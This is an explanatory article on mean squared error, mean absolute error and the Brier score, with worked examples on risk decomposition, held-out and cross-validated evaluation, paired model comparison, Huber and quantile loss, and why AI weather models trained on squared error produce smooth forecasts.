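# Loss-based measures of prediction performance: mean squared error, mean absolute error and the Brier score

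## What expected loss is and how it is measured

A loss function assigns a penalty to a prediction once the outcome is known. If a forecaster predicts a high of 20 degrees and the high is 22, the squared error is 4 and the absolute error is 2. The usual way to measure how well a model predicts is to average these penalties over many cases. Mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) are two such averages, and the Brier score is the mean squared error of predicted probabilities. Lower values are better for all three.

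The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that verifying weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. Researchers have largely settled on squared error. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found that 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in *Monthly Weather Review* used squared error, while 8 used absolute error. Among businesses, however, absolute percentage error was the most common choice in three of the four surveys he collected.

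### Risk belongs to a model, a loss and a population

Write Y for the outcome, X for the inputs, and g for a model that someone has already fitted, so that g(X) is its prediction. The loss L(y, p) is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. The risk of g in a population P is

R(g; P) = E_P[L(Y, g(X))],

where E_P stands for the average over cases drawn at random from P. The model stays fixed throughout. All the randomness lies in which cases turn up and how they turn out. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, define risk in this way for a stated target population, and they do not require the model to be a correct description of anything. A crude rule of thumb has a risk just as a careful regression does.

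A risk of 0.17 therefore depends on the loss and the population as well as the model. Switching from squared error to absolute error changes the number, and sometimes the ranking of two models, because expected squared error is minimized by predicting the mean of the outcome and expected absolute error by predicting its median. Evaluating the same model with the same loss on the general public instead of patients at a specialist clinic also changes the number, possibly for reasons that have little to do with the model.

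The common measures follow from the choice of L:

- MSE = E[(Y − g(X))²]
- root MSE = √MSE, which is back in the units of the outcome
- MAE = E|Y − g(X)|
- Brier score = E[(Y − g(X))²], where Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and g(X) is the predicted probability of the event

The Brier score uses the same formula as MSE. The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, treats the Brier score as another name for squared error in classification. Users can misread the scores from scikit-learn's automated model-selection tools, which flip the sign of every loss so that higher is better. *Metrics and scoring* therefore lists MSE as "neg_mean_squared_error".

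Nobody can compute a risk directly, since that would take the whole population. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on a sample of n cases:

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, g(xᵢ)).

Here is the arithmetic for five days on which a forecaster gave both a high temperature and a probability of rain.

| Day | Predicted high | Actual high | Squared error | Absolute error | Predicted chance of rain | Rain (1 = yes) | Squared error of the probability |
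|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 19 | 25 | 36 | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 23 | 20 | 9 | 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Average | | | 10 | 2.4 | | | 0.158 |

The MSE is 10 squared degrees, the root MSE about 3.2 degrees, the MAE 2.4 degrees and the Brier score 0.158. Day 4 makes up 72% of the total squared error but only half of the total absolute error.

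### Irreducible loss and excess risk

Some of this loss would remain even for a perfect forecaster. Let m(X) = E[Y | X], the average outcome among cases that share the same inputs. Adding and subtracting m(X) inside the squared error gives

(Y − g(X))² = (Y − m(X))² + 2(Y − m(X))(m(X) − g(X)) + (m(X) − g(X))².

Now average over cases with one particular value of X. Among those cases m(X) − g(X) is a constant, and Y − m(X) averages to zero by the definition of m, so the middle product drops out. The average of (Y − m(X))² is simply the variance of the outcome among those cases. Averaging once more, over X, leaves

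E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(m(X) − g(X))²].

The term E[Var(Y | X)] is the irreducible loss. It does not depend on the model g, so no choice of g can lower it. The remainder, E[(m(X) − g(X))²], is the excess risk, which is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the best prediction that the inputs allow. The derivation assumes only that the outcome and the predictions have finite variance, so the result holds however inaccurate the model is.

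Suppose a model predicts rain from a barometer alone. On half of all days the barometer is falling and the chance of rain is 80%; on the other half it is rising and the chance is 20%. An outcome coded 0 or 1 that equals 1 with probability m has variance m(1 − m), which is 0.16 on both kinds of day, so the irreducible Brier loss is 0.16. A model that predicts 70% and 30% differs from the true probabilities by 0.1 every day, so its excess risk is 0.1² = 0.01 and its risk is 0.17. A model that always predicts 50% differs by 0.3, so its excess risk is 0.09 and its risk is 0.25.

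Without the barometer, the best available prediction is 50% and the irreducible loss is 0.25. "Irreducible" means only that the loss can't be reduced with these inputs in this population, and a new instrument can reduce it.

The example also shows that a score alone is weak evidence of a model's quality. The timid model is close to the best possible, since 94% of its loss is irreducible, but in an easier setting a poor model could have the same loss of 0.17. Because m(X) is unknown in practice, we can reason about the split between reducible and irreducible loss but seldom observe it.

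Other losses also have an excess risk, which is the model's risk minus the lowest risk that any function of the inputs could reach. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries, trace the excess to several sources. The family of models may be too simple to contain the best prediction. The training sample is finite, so the member of the family that performs best on it is usually not the one that performs best in the population. The fitting algorithm may also stop before it finds the member that performs best on the sample.

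### Fitting a model and judging it

A fitting procedure also minimises a loss, which may differ from the loss later used to evaluate the predictions. Fissler and colleagues call the first a "loss function" and the second a "scoring function", though the same function can serve both purposes. Many fitting procedures add a penalty for complexity to the average loss to keep the model from fitting noise. This penalty doesn't belong in the evaluation, which assesses only the predictions.

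Their own case study shows what can happen when the loss used for fitting differs from the loss used for evaluation. On a data set of 82,017 workers' compensation claims, they fitted several models of the final cost of a claim, intending to compare them all by the Gamma deviance, a loss that depends only on the ratio of the actual amount to the predicted one. One model was an ordinary least-squares regression on the logarithm of the cost. Squared error on a logarithmic scale does not target the average cost in money, so after converting the predictions back to money, they had to multiply them all by about 6.6 to correct the bias. scikit-learn recommends choosing one loss that suits the quantity of interest and using it for both fitting and evaluation, which avoids this kind of problem. This is a sensible default but not a requirement, because a model's risk does not depend on how the model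 was produced.

What no evaluation should reuse is the training data. A fitted model has adapted itself to the accidents of its training cases. If the noise in one outcome happened to be high, the fit moved up towards it, and the model's error on that case is smaller than it deserves to be. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the size of the effect for squared error. Compare the training loss with the loss on fresh outcomes at the same input values. The expected gap, which statisticians call optimism, is

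(2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ĝ(xᵢ)),

where ĝ is the model fitted to these data. The more each outcome pulls its own prediction towards itself, the more the training loss flatters. For least squares with p coefficients and noise variance σ², the formula comes to 2σ²p/n.

With 100 cases, 20 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the optimism is 0.40. If the linear model is true and the inputs follow a normal distribution, the training MSE averages 0.80, while the expected MSE is 1.20 for fresh outcomes at the same inputs and 1.25 for entirely new cases. The irreducible loss is 1, so the average training loss is lower than the risk of any possible model, including the true one.

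### Held-out cases and the standard error

The remedy is to score the model on cases that played no part in fitting it. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces the idea to a 1931 study by Larson, who observed that people ordinarily use a regression equation on data other than those it came from. If the held-out cases are an independent random sample from P, each of them contributes a loss whose expected value is exactly R(g; P), and the average is an unbiased estimate of the risk. (The root MSE is a slight exception. The square root of an unbiased estimate comes out a little low on average.)

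The average loss has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n individual losses. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average. In the five-day example, the squared temperature errors have a standard deviation of about 15, so the MSE of 10 has a standard error of 6.7. This standard error is itself imprecise with so few cases, but it is large enough to show that five days are too few to judge a forecaster.

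Measuring expected loss on held-out cases depends mainly on two conditions, and people often break both. The first is that the held-out cases must play no part in any decision about the model. Fissler and colleagues divide the data into a training set for fitting, a validation set for tuning and choosing among candidates, and a test set that nobody looks at until the choice is final. They give the example of 1,000 random forests (models that average many decision trees) that differ only in the random seed. The forest with the lowest loss on the validation set got there by luck, and it will probably do worse on an independent test set. A less visible leak occurs when the same customer has one record in the training set and another in the test set, because the model has then been trained on part of the answer.

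The other condition is that the held-out cases are independent of one another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the ordinary theory of standard errors to tests of language models, where questions often come in groups. The reading-comprehension test DROP asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the groups raised it to 1.34. Patients from the same hospital or days within the same spell of weather raise the same problem. The effective number of cases lies between the number of groups and the total number of cases.

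### Comparing two models on the same cases

Most evaluations are meant to compare models, and the standard error of a single score is a poor guide to that comparison. Suppose two models that predict probabilities have Brier scores of 0.170 and 0.175 on 1,000 held-out cases, and the individual losses of each have a standard deviation of 0.2. Each score then has a standard error of 0.2/√1,000, or about 0.0063.

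If the scores came from two separate samples of 1,000, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0063² + 0.0063²), about 0.0089. The gap of 0.005 is little more than half of that, too small to distinguish from chance. If both models instead predicted the same 1,000 cases, one can subtract the losses case by case. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of their average is 0.05/√1,000, about 0.0016. The gap is then more than three standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.002 to 0.008. Separate samples would need about 32,000 cases for each model to reach the same precision.

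The gain comes from the covariance of the two losses. For losses A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

When the losses rise and fall together, the covariance cancels most of the variance. With equal variances, the variance of the difference is 1 − ρ times its unpaired value, where ρ is the correlation. The example above implies a correlation of about 0.97. That is high, though not strange for two decent models with similar inputs. Under squared error there is an exact expression for the difference on one case, if the two predictions are a and b:

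(Y − a)² − (Y − b)² = (b − a)(2Y − a − b).

For probabilities, the last bracket never exceeds 2 in size, so two models whose predictions differ by 0.02 can differ in loss by at most 0.04 on any case. If it pours on a day when every sign pointed to sunshine, both models have a large loss, and subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the loss they share. On average, the subtraction also removes the irreducible loss, so within one population the difference between two models' risks equals the difference between their excess risks.

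Miller calls the reduction in variance "free", which is true if the individual losses, or at least their correlation, are available. Two published averages and their standard errors are not enough to calculate it.

The benefit of pairing depends heavily on the setting. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analyzed HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for language models that solve about half of them. Two models must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance at the 5% level without pairing, and pairing lowers that threshold only to 8 points. The reduction is small because a language model often answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next, and pairing cannot cancel noise that the two models do not share. Averaging each model's answers over repeated attempts removes much of that noise and, combined with pairing, lowers the threshold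 to between 2 and 4 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to a joint test of several models, which leads to the same conclusion as the paired interval when there are only two.

### Cross-validation and the average over training sets

When there are few cases, holding some out leaves even fewer for fitting the model. Cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and testing. The analyst divides the data into K parts, usually five to ten, fits the model on all parts but one, and records the losses on the part left out. The analyst repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages all n losses to get the cross-validation estimate of expected loss.

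That average comes from K different models, and the model that goes into use is normally yet another, refitted on all the data. The risk of this fitted model, R(ĝ; P), depends on its particular training set, whereas the average risk over possible training sets of the same size describes the fitting procedure. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, point out that a practitioner about to deploy a particular model cares most about that model's risk, while the average may suit a researcher who compares procedures. Under squared error, the average risk exceeds the irreducible loss by the sum of a squared bias and a variance. The bias comes from predictions that are off even on average over training sets, and the variance from predictions that vary between training sets.

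Bates and colleagues proved that, for least-squares regression with normal noise of constant variance, cross-validation estimates the average risk better than it estimates the risk of the fitted model, even though it uses that model's own data. In that setting, the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals of the fit, while the true risk of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients, and classical theory shows that residuals and coefficients are independent given the inputs. Cross-validation on a second data set with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes would therefore be exactly as informative about the first model's risk as cross-validation on the first data set.

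How much this matters depends on the size of the model relative to the data. If the number of coefficients stays fixed while the number of cases grows, the gap between the two risks shrinks faster than the error of the estimate, so the distinction matters less. It matters in practice when the number of coefficients is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases, as in their simulation with 20 inputs and 100 cases. The proof covers only least squares, so the result is a reason for caution with a neural network or a forest but is not proven for them. A single split has the same limitation if one refits the model on all the data afterwards. Scoring a particular model on held-out cases estimates that model's own risk, provided the model is not changed afterwards.

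Cross-validation also has a small bias. Lei shows that it gives an unbiased estimate of the average risk of models fitted at the reduced training size, which is 900 cases when 1,000 are split into ten parts. Since models usually improve with more data, the estimate tends to be slightly high for a model fitted on all 1,000.

The standard error is the bigger problem. The formula s/√n assumes independent losses, but cross-validation uses every case to fit the models that predict the others. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs. The usual intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 10%. An earlier theorem rules out any unbiased estimate of the variance from a single run, so Bates and colleagues proposed a nested scheme that repeats cross-validation inside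 subsets of the data. Its intervals came close to the intended coverage in many of their examples.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derive an exact formula for the variance of cross-validation estimates, which separates each case's role in training from its role in testing. They show that splitting into K parts gives every case the same weight in each role, which to a first approximation makes the variance as small as it can be for a given training size. Repeated random splits use some cases more often than others, which adds noise. O'Connell and Speiser also note that some published intervals are meant to cover the average risk over training sets, and others the average risk of the K models fitted in that run.

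Even with paired losses, a cross-validation interval for the difference between two models can be unreliable. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) compared two versions of the Lasso, a regression method that shrinks coefficients towards zero, with slightly different amounts of shrinkage. The interval worked well for either version alone, but for the difference between them it missed the true value far too often, even with more data. As the sample grows, the two versions make increasingly similar predictions, and the case-to-case spread of their loss difference shrinks towards zero. The interval leaves out the variation that comes from refitting on slightly different training sets, which also shrinks, but not fast enough to be negligible beside that spread. This problem does not arise when two already fitted models are scored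 on the same held-out cases, because the training sets no longer vary.

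## Squared error against absolute error

Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 20, and a forecaster has to predict it with a single number. Two natural choices are the mean, 6, and the median, 3.

| Prediction | Size of the error for each outcome | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 14 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 17 | 59 | 4.2 |

Predicting 6 gives the lower mean squared error, and predicting 3 gives the lower mean absolute error. More data would not show which prediction is better, because the table already lists every possible outcome with its correct probability. A prediction of 3 is closer to four of the five outcomes, but 6 has a smaller error on the fifth.

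### Why one loss favors the mean and the other the median

For squared error, the proof is the decomposition from the previous section, applied to a constant prediction a. If μ is the mean of Y, then

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − a)².

The variance does not depend on a, and the second term is zero only when a = μ. In the example the variance is 50, and moving the prediction from 6 to 3 adds 3² = 9.

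For absolute error, imagine raising the prediction a by a step δ that is too small to pass any outcome. Every outcome at or below a is now δ further away, and every outcome above a is δ closer. The expected absolute error changes by

δ [P(Y ≤ a) − P(Y > a)].

This is negative as long as more than half of the probability lies above a, and positive once more than half lies at or below it, so the expected absolute error is lowest at the median. In the example, lowering the prediction from 6 to 4 moves it closer to four outcomes and further from one, which reduces the expected error by 0.6 per unit, or 1.2. Lowering it from 4 to 3 reduces the error by another 0.2, so the total reduction is 1.4, from 5.6 to 4.2. With an even number of outcomes, more than one prediction may minimise the expected error, as every prediction between 2 and 3 does for the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4.

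Both arguments apply separately at each value of the inputs. The best possible model under squared error therefore predicts the mean outcome among cases with the same inputs, and the best under absolute error predicts their median. The mean and median are equal when outcomes are spread symmetrically, but differ when the distribution is skewed, as it is for rainfall, incomes and insurance claims.

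### The case for squared error

Adding the means of several quantities gives the mean of their total, but the same is not generally true of medians. Suppose the five outcomes are the claims, in thousands of dollars, that five policyholders will make, and nobody can tell in advance who will make which. An insurer that charges each of them the mean collects 30, exactly what it will pay out. If it charges each of them the median instead, it collects 15 and loses the other 15. Anyone who predicts quantities in order to total them therefore needs the mean, which is the prediction that minimizes expected squared error.

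Squared error also has simpler algebra. Missing the best prediction by 3 always adds 9 to the mean squared error, whatever the distribution of outcomes. The amount the same miss adds to the mean absolute error depends on where the outcomes lie. In the example, moving the prediction from 3 to 6 adds 1.4. It would add 3 if every outcome were 3, and nothing if half the outcomes were 0 and half were 10. For this reason, absolute error has no equivalent of squared error's split into irreducible loss, squared bias and variance.

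A further argument rests on probability theory, and Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, sets it out for earth scientists. Suppose each outcome equals the model's prediction f(x) plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the observed data, is then

−n log σ − (n/2) log 2π − (1/2σ²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

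Only the last term depends on the predictions, so the model with the lowest MSE makes the data most probable, provided the noise is normal and has the same variance for every case.

One large miss may do more harm than several small ones. An error of 10 adds as much squared error as a hundred errors of 1, but only as much absolute error as ten of them. If a town's flood wall stands half a metre above the predicted crest, the town stays dry every time the prediction is 20 centimetres too low, but floods if it is two metres too low.

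### The case for absolute error

An MAE of 4.2 has a plain meaning, which is that the prediction misses by 4.2 on average, in the units of the outcome. The root MSE has the same units but a less direct meaning. For the prediction of 6 it is 7.1, which is larger than four of the five errors. The conference abstract *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017) gives the exact relation between the two measures:

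RMSE² = MAE² + Var(|error|).

The root MSE thus reflects both the average size of the errors and how much their sizes vary. For the prediction of 6, the MSE of 50 is the square of the mean absolute error, 5.6², plus the variance of the absolute errors, 18.6. For the prediction of 3, the median, the MSE of 59 is 4.2² plus 41.4. The median has the higher MSE only because its absolute errors vary more.

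Absolute error also gives extreme cases less influence than squared error does. When the prediction is 6, the outcome 20 accounts for 78% of the squared error but half of the absolute error. If the 20 were a typing error for 2, correcting it would move the mean from 6 to 2.4 but the median only from 3 to 2. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gathered estimates of how often data contain gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points and copying mistakes, and concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values seemed to be the rule. A spot check of medical data at one clinic had found 8 to 12%.

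The likelihood argument supports MAE when the noise follows a Laplace distribution, because the model with the lowest MAE then makes the data most probable. This distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal, with a density proportional to exp(−|error|/b), where b sets the spread. Hodson suggests daily rainfall as a case where errors tend towards this shape.

How much weight an extreme case deserves depends on where it came from. A mistyped record contains no information about future outcomes, so it should not decide which model is better, but a genuine claim of 20 has to be paid. Hampel, a leading advocate of methods that resist outliers, made an exception for quantities such as income, where the large values are real and the analyst wants the expected value. He thought that in such cases one could only study the tail of the distribution with great care and otherwise "hope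 and pray".

### Fisher, Eddington and Tukey

The astronomer Arthur Eddington and the statistician Ronald Fisher argued about the two measures a century ago, though as ways of estimating the spread of measurements, not of scoring predictions. In a 1914 book on the movements of stars, Eddington noted that the mean absolute deviation might do better in practice than the supposedly optimal mean square. In *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation* (1920), Fisher stressed that for strictly normal data the mean deviation is only 88% efficient, which means it needs about 114 observations to match the precision that the standard deviation reaches with 100. According to Hodson, Fisher let Eddington add a footnote replying that absolute errors often gave better results because real observations usually include some outliers.

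The 88% comes from comparing two variances, each divided by the square of the quantity being estimated. In large samples of n errors with mean zero, these relative variances are

- standard deviation: (1/4n) × (E[error⁴] / E[error²]² − 1)
- mean deviation: (1/n) × (E[error²] / E[|error|]² − 1)

For normal errors, the first ratio is 3 and the second is π/2. The relative variances are then 0.5/n and 0.571/n, and the first divided by the second is 0.88. The precision of the standard deviation depends on the fourth power of the errors, which a few large errors can greatly increase.

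In 1960 the statistician John Tukey worked out how few it takes. He started from normal errors and replaced a small share of them with draws from a normal distribution three times as wide. As Hampel reports, with a correction by the statistician Peter Huber, replacing 0.18% of the errors is enough to make the mean deviation the more precise measure. The formulas above give these relative standard errors for 1,000 observations:

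| Share of errors from the wider distribution | Standard deviation | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24% | 2.39% |
| 0.18% | 2.42% | 2.41% |
| 5% | 4.08% | 2.86% |

At 5% contamination, the standard deviation needs about twice as many observations as the mean deviation for the same precision. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with seeing that the danger lies in departures from normality that analysts can barely detect or cannot detect at all, because they notice gross ones. Hampel added that even large, high-quality samples in astronomy and geodesy have slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. He also pointed out that the mean deviation is not truly robust either, and that better estimators exist.

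Tukey's result carries over to model evaluation in one respect. When errors have heavy tails, a test set of a given size gives a more precise estimate of the MAE than of the MSE, because the standard error of an MSE depends on the fourth powers of the errors, while that of an MAE depends only on their squares. This is an advantage in a close comparison, but it doesn't justify using the MAE when someone needs the mean, as the insurer in the example does.

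### The dispute in the geosciences

The argument started again in climate research, over how to score models. In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE) over the root mean square error*, Willmott and Matsuura (2005) called the root MSE an inappropriate measure of average error because it varies with the average size of the errors, their variability, and the square root of their number. They constructed sets of four errors that all had an MAE of 2 but whose root MSE ranged from 2 to 4. It was lowest when all four errors were of size 2, and highest when three were zero and the fourth was 8.

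Willmott and Matsuura extended their argument with Scott Robeson in a 2017 article in Eos, a magazine for earth scientists. For weather stations across South America, they predicted each station's monthly rainfall from its neighbors and compared the two measures over five years. The root MSE exceeded the MAE by a margin that varied erratically and tended to be larger at some of the wetter stations near the equator. They concluded that measures based on sums of squares overestimate the average error, and that policy makers who rely on the root MSEs in international climate reports probably underestimate how accurate the models are.

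The examples prove that one cannot calculate the MAE from the root MSE alone, but they show that the root MSE is an overestimate only if one already assumes that the MAE is the true average error. The argument about sample size is even weaker, because a larger number of errors, n, raises the upper limit of the root MSE (√n times the MAE) without necessarily raising the root MSE itself.

Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, showed this by simulation. They drew normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, five times for each sample size. With four errors, the root MSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48. With 100 or more, it stayed within 5% of the true value, and with 100,000 it was 1.00 every time. The MAE settled at √(2/π), or about 0.80. They also reversed the earlier example by showing that it is just as easy to construct sets of errors with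 the same root MSE but different MAEs.

Critics had also objected that squared measures violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Distances of 2, 3 and 4 satisfy the rule, since 4 is less than 2 + 3, but their squares do not, since 16 is more than 4 + 9. Chai and Draxler pointed out that this objection applies to the MSE, but proved that the root MSE obeys the rule.

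They argued that the root MSE describes normal errors well, makes it easier to calculate how the loss responds to a change in a model's parameters, and often separates models better because it gives more weight to large errors. They did not claim that it was better in general, and they recommended reporting several measures. The weak point in their argument is the assumption that errors are normal. Their simulation used normal errors, so it could not test this assumption. They also mentioned an earlier comparison of predicted nitrogen dioxide with satellite observations, in which the root MSE was 1.63 to 2.29 times the MAE. For normal errors centered on zero the ratio is 1.25, and a constant bias can only lower it. The nitrogen dioxide errors therefore had much heavier tails than a single normal distribution, perhaps because their spread varied from place to place.

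Hodson called the choice a false dichotomy, since each measure is optimal for a different distribution of errors and the choice should depend on how the errors are distributed. He prefers to compare the two assumptions by the ratio of their likelihoods. If the analyst gives each distribution its best-fitting spread, the log-likelihood of n errors is −n(log RMSE + ½ log 2π + ½) for the normal and −n(log MAE + log 2 + 1) for the Laplace. The Laplace therefore fits better whenever the root MSE is more than about 1.32 times the MAE. By that standard, absolute error is the better measure for the nitrogen dioxide errors. In the five-outcome example, a Laplace distribution centered on 3 makes the data about 3.4 times as probable as a normal distribution centered on 6 does. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether either shape is right.

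Often neither squared error nor absolute error is appropriate. In that case, Hodson recommends improving the model, transforming the data, using a robust measure or writing down a more realistic likelihood. Taking logarithms, for instance, works well for a river that never runs dry but fails where flows are often near zero, because a logarithmic scale makes the step from 0.001 to 1 as large as the step from 1 to 1,000. Hodson disagrees with Chai and Draxler about reporting both measures. He argues that if the evidence clearly supports one error distribution, the second number is unnecessary and may confuse readers.

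His argument shows which measure best identifies the model that produced the data, if the shape of the noise is known, but it does not address what the user of a prediction stands to lose. An insurer could fit a model of claims with a heavy-tailed likelihood and still need to charge the mean that the fitted model implies. When two models rank differently under MSE and MAE, the first step is therefore to establish whether the user needs a mean or a median.

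### Huber loss and quantile loss

One can also combine the two losses. Huber proposed a loss in 1964 that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With a threshold a, it is

- ½ error², if the error is no larger than a
- a |error| − ½a², if the error is larger than a

The two pieces meet at a with the same slope. A very large threshold gives squared error (halved), and a very small one behaves like absolute error, so the best prediction moves from the mean to the median as the threshold shrinks. For the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 and a threshold of 3, the best prediction is 3.25. The errors of the four small outcomes then sum to −3, which balances the large outcome's contribution, capped at 3. Replacing 20 by 2,000 would leave the best prediction at 3.25 but raise the mean to 402.

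Australia's Bureau of Meteorology adopted this loss to compare its meteorologists' temperature forecasts with automated ones (Taggart, 2022, *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*). The bureau had never specified whether a forecast should be a mean, a median or something else. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the public hardly minds an error of one degree, minds an error of four or five, and sees little difference between eight and nine. The team therefore preferred five errors of one degree to four perfect forecasts and an error of four. It also preferred an error of nine followed by a perfect forecast to an error of eight followed by one of four.

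| Average loss | Five errors of 1° | Four perfect forecasts, one error of 4° | One error of 9°, one perfect forecast | One error of 8°, one of 4° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6 |
| MSE | 1 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 40 |
| Huber loss, threshold 3° | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

MAE violates the first preference and MSE the second, while Huber loss satisfies both. However, Huber loss requires choosing a threshold in the units of the outcome, and its best prediction is harder to explain than a mean or a median. Taggart's team chose the threshold by considering which errors matter to the forecast's users, which is better than adopting a software library's default.

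Quantile loss, another generalization of absolute error, weights predictions that are too low differently from those that are too high. For a level α between 0 and 1, it multiplies the absolute error by α when the outcome exceeds the prediction and by 1 − α when the outcome falls short. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by α per unit for every outcome above it and increases the loss by 1 − α per unit for every outcome at or below it. These changes balance when a share α of the outcomes lies at or below the prediction, so the best prediction is the α-quantile. At α = ½, the loss is half the absolute error and the best prediction is the median.

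If running short costs a shopkeeper seven dollars per unit and overstocking costs three, then α is 0.7. For the five outcomes, a prediction of 4 has an average quantile loss of 2.6, compared with 2.7 for the median and 2.8 for the mean, so the shopkeeper should stock 4.

Taggart combines the two ideas in a version of Huber loss with unequal rates and unequal thresholds. In *Deep Huber quantile regression networks*, Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues (2025) train neural networks on this loss to predict house prices in Melbourne and Boston. They are motivated by investment decisions in which both profits and losses are capped. Networks trained on ordinary quantile loss are a limiting case of theirs.

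### Smooth forecasts from AI weather models

AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere, usually as values on a grid. Developers have trained many of them on squared error, which tends to make their forecast maps smoother than real weather, especially at long range.

A storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of three cells. Each cell is equally likely, and nothing the forecaster can observe reveals which one.

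| Forecast | Rain in the three cells (mm) | Total expected squared error | Total expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the rain evenly | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 66.7 | 13.3 |
| Predict no rain | 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Pick one cell | 10, 0, 0 | 133.3 | 13.3 |

A forecast that picks one cell is right one time in three. Otherwise it is wrong by 10 mm in two cells, the one where rain was forecast and the one where it fell, which meteorologists call the double penalty. As a result, the only forecast in the table that looks like a real storm has the highest squared error. The lowest belongs to a forecast of light drizzle over all three cells, which is certain not to happen.

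Predicting no rain at all gives the lowest expected absolute error, because each cell will stay dry with probability two thirds and its median is therefore zero. For Huber loss with a threshold of 3 mm, the best prediction is 1.5 mm in every cell, which is just as flat and leaves out more than half of the rain. For quantile loss at level 0.9, it is 10 mm in every cell, three times what will fall. All of these losses score one map cell by cell, and none of them makes a realistic map the best prediction.

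The smoothing under squared error follows from a general identity. With m(X) for the mean outcome given the inputs, as before,

Var(Y) = Var(m(X)) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The best possible predictions therefore have a lower variance than the weather, and the difference is exactly the irreducible loss. As forecasts extend further ahead, the irreducible loss grows and the best prediction moves closer to the long-run average for the place and season. A larger network could sharpen the maps only by extracting more information from the inputs, and it would not remove this effect.

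Whether the smoothness is a defect depends on the forecast's use. A hydrologist who wants the total rainfall over a river basin that contains all three cells gets the right answer, 10 mm, from the even spread. A town in one of the cells gets a forecast of 3.3 mm but will receive either 10 mm or none. A lower MSE can come from better knowledge of the atmosphere or merely from smoother maps. Comparing the variability of the forecasts with that of the observed weather helps to distinguish these causes.

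Developers have also trained models to generate many possible maps, with a loss that scores the whole set. A common choice for each cell is

E|F − y| − ½ E|F − F′|,

where F and F′ are independent draws from the model and y is what happened. The first term is an absolute error, and the second gives credit for spread among the draws. For a single fixed map the second term is zero, so the lowest possible total in the storm example is still 10. A model that puts all the rain in one cell, chosen afresh at random for each draw, has an expected loss of only 6.7 over the three cells, the lowest that any forecast can reach here. Each of its maps shows a realistic storm. The loss still treats every cell separately, however, so a model that decided on rain independently in each cell would have the same 6.7, even though some of its maps would show three storms and others none.

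## Matching the loss to the quantity being predicted

Many requests for a forecast do not say whether the answer should be a mean, a median or something else. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) compares the wording of several inflation surveys. The Livingston survey just asks economists for their "forecast". The Michigan Survey of Consumers asks by what percentage people "expect" prices to change, which a statistician would read as a request for the mean. Someone who thinks inflation will be 2% with probability 7/8 and 10% with probability 1/8 could honestly answer 2% (the median) or 3% (the mean).

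Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, examined a survey that collects both single predictions and probabilities from the same economists. Most predictions of growth and inflation were close to the center of the forecaster's own distribution. The rest tended to give a more favorable view of the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or most likely value. Two forecasters with identical beliefs can therefore report different numbers, and the resulting difference in their errors would not reflect a difference in skill.

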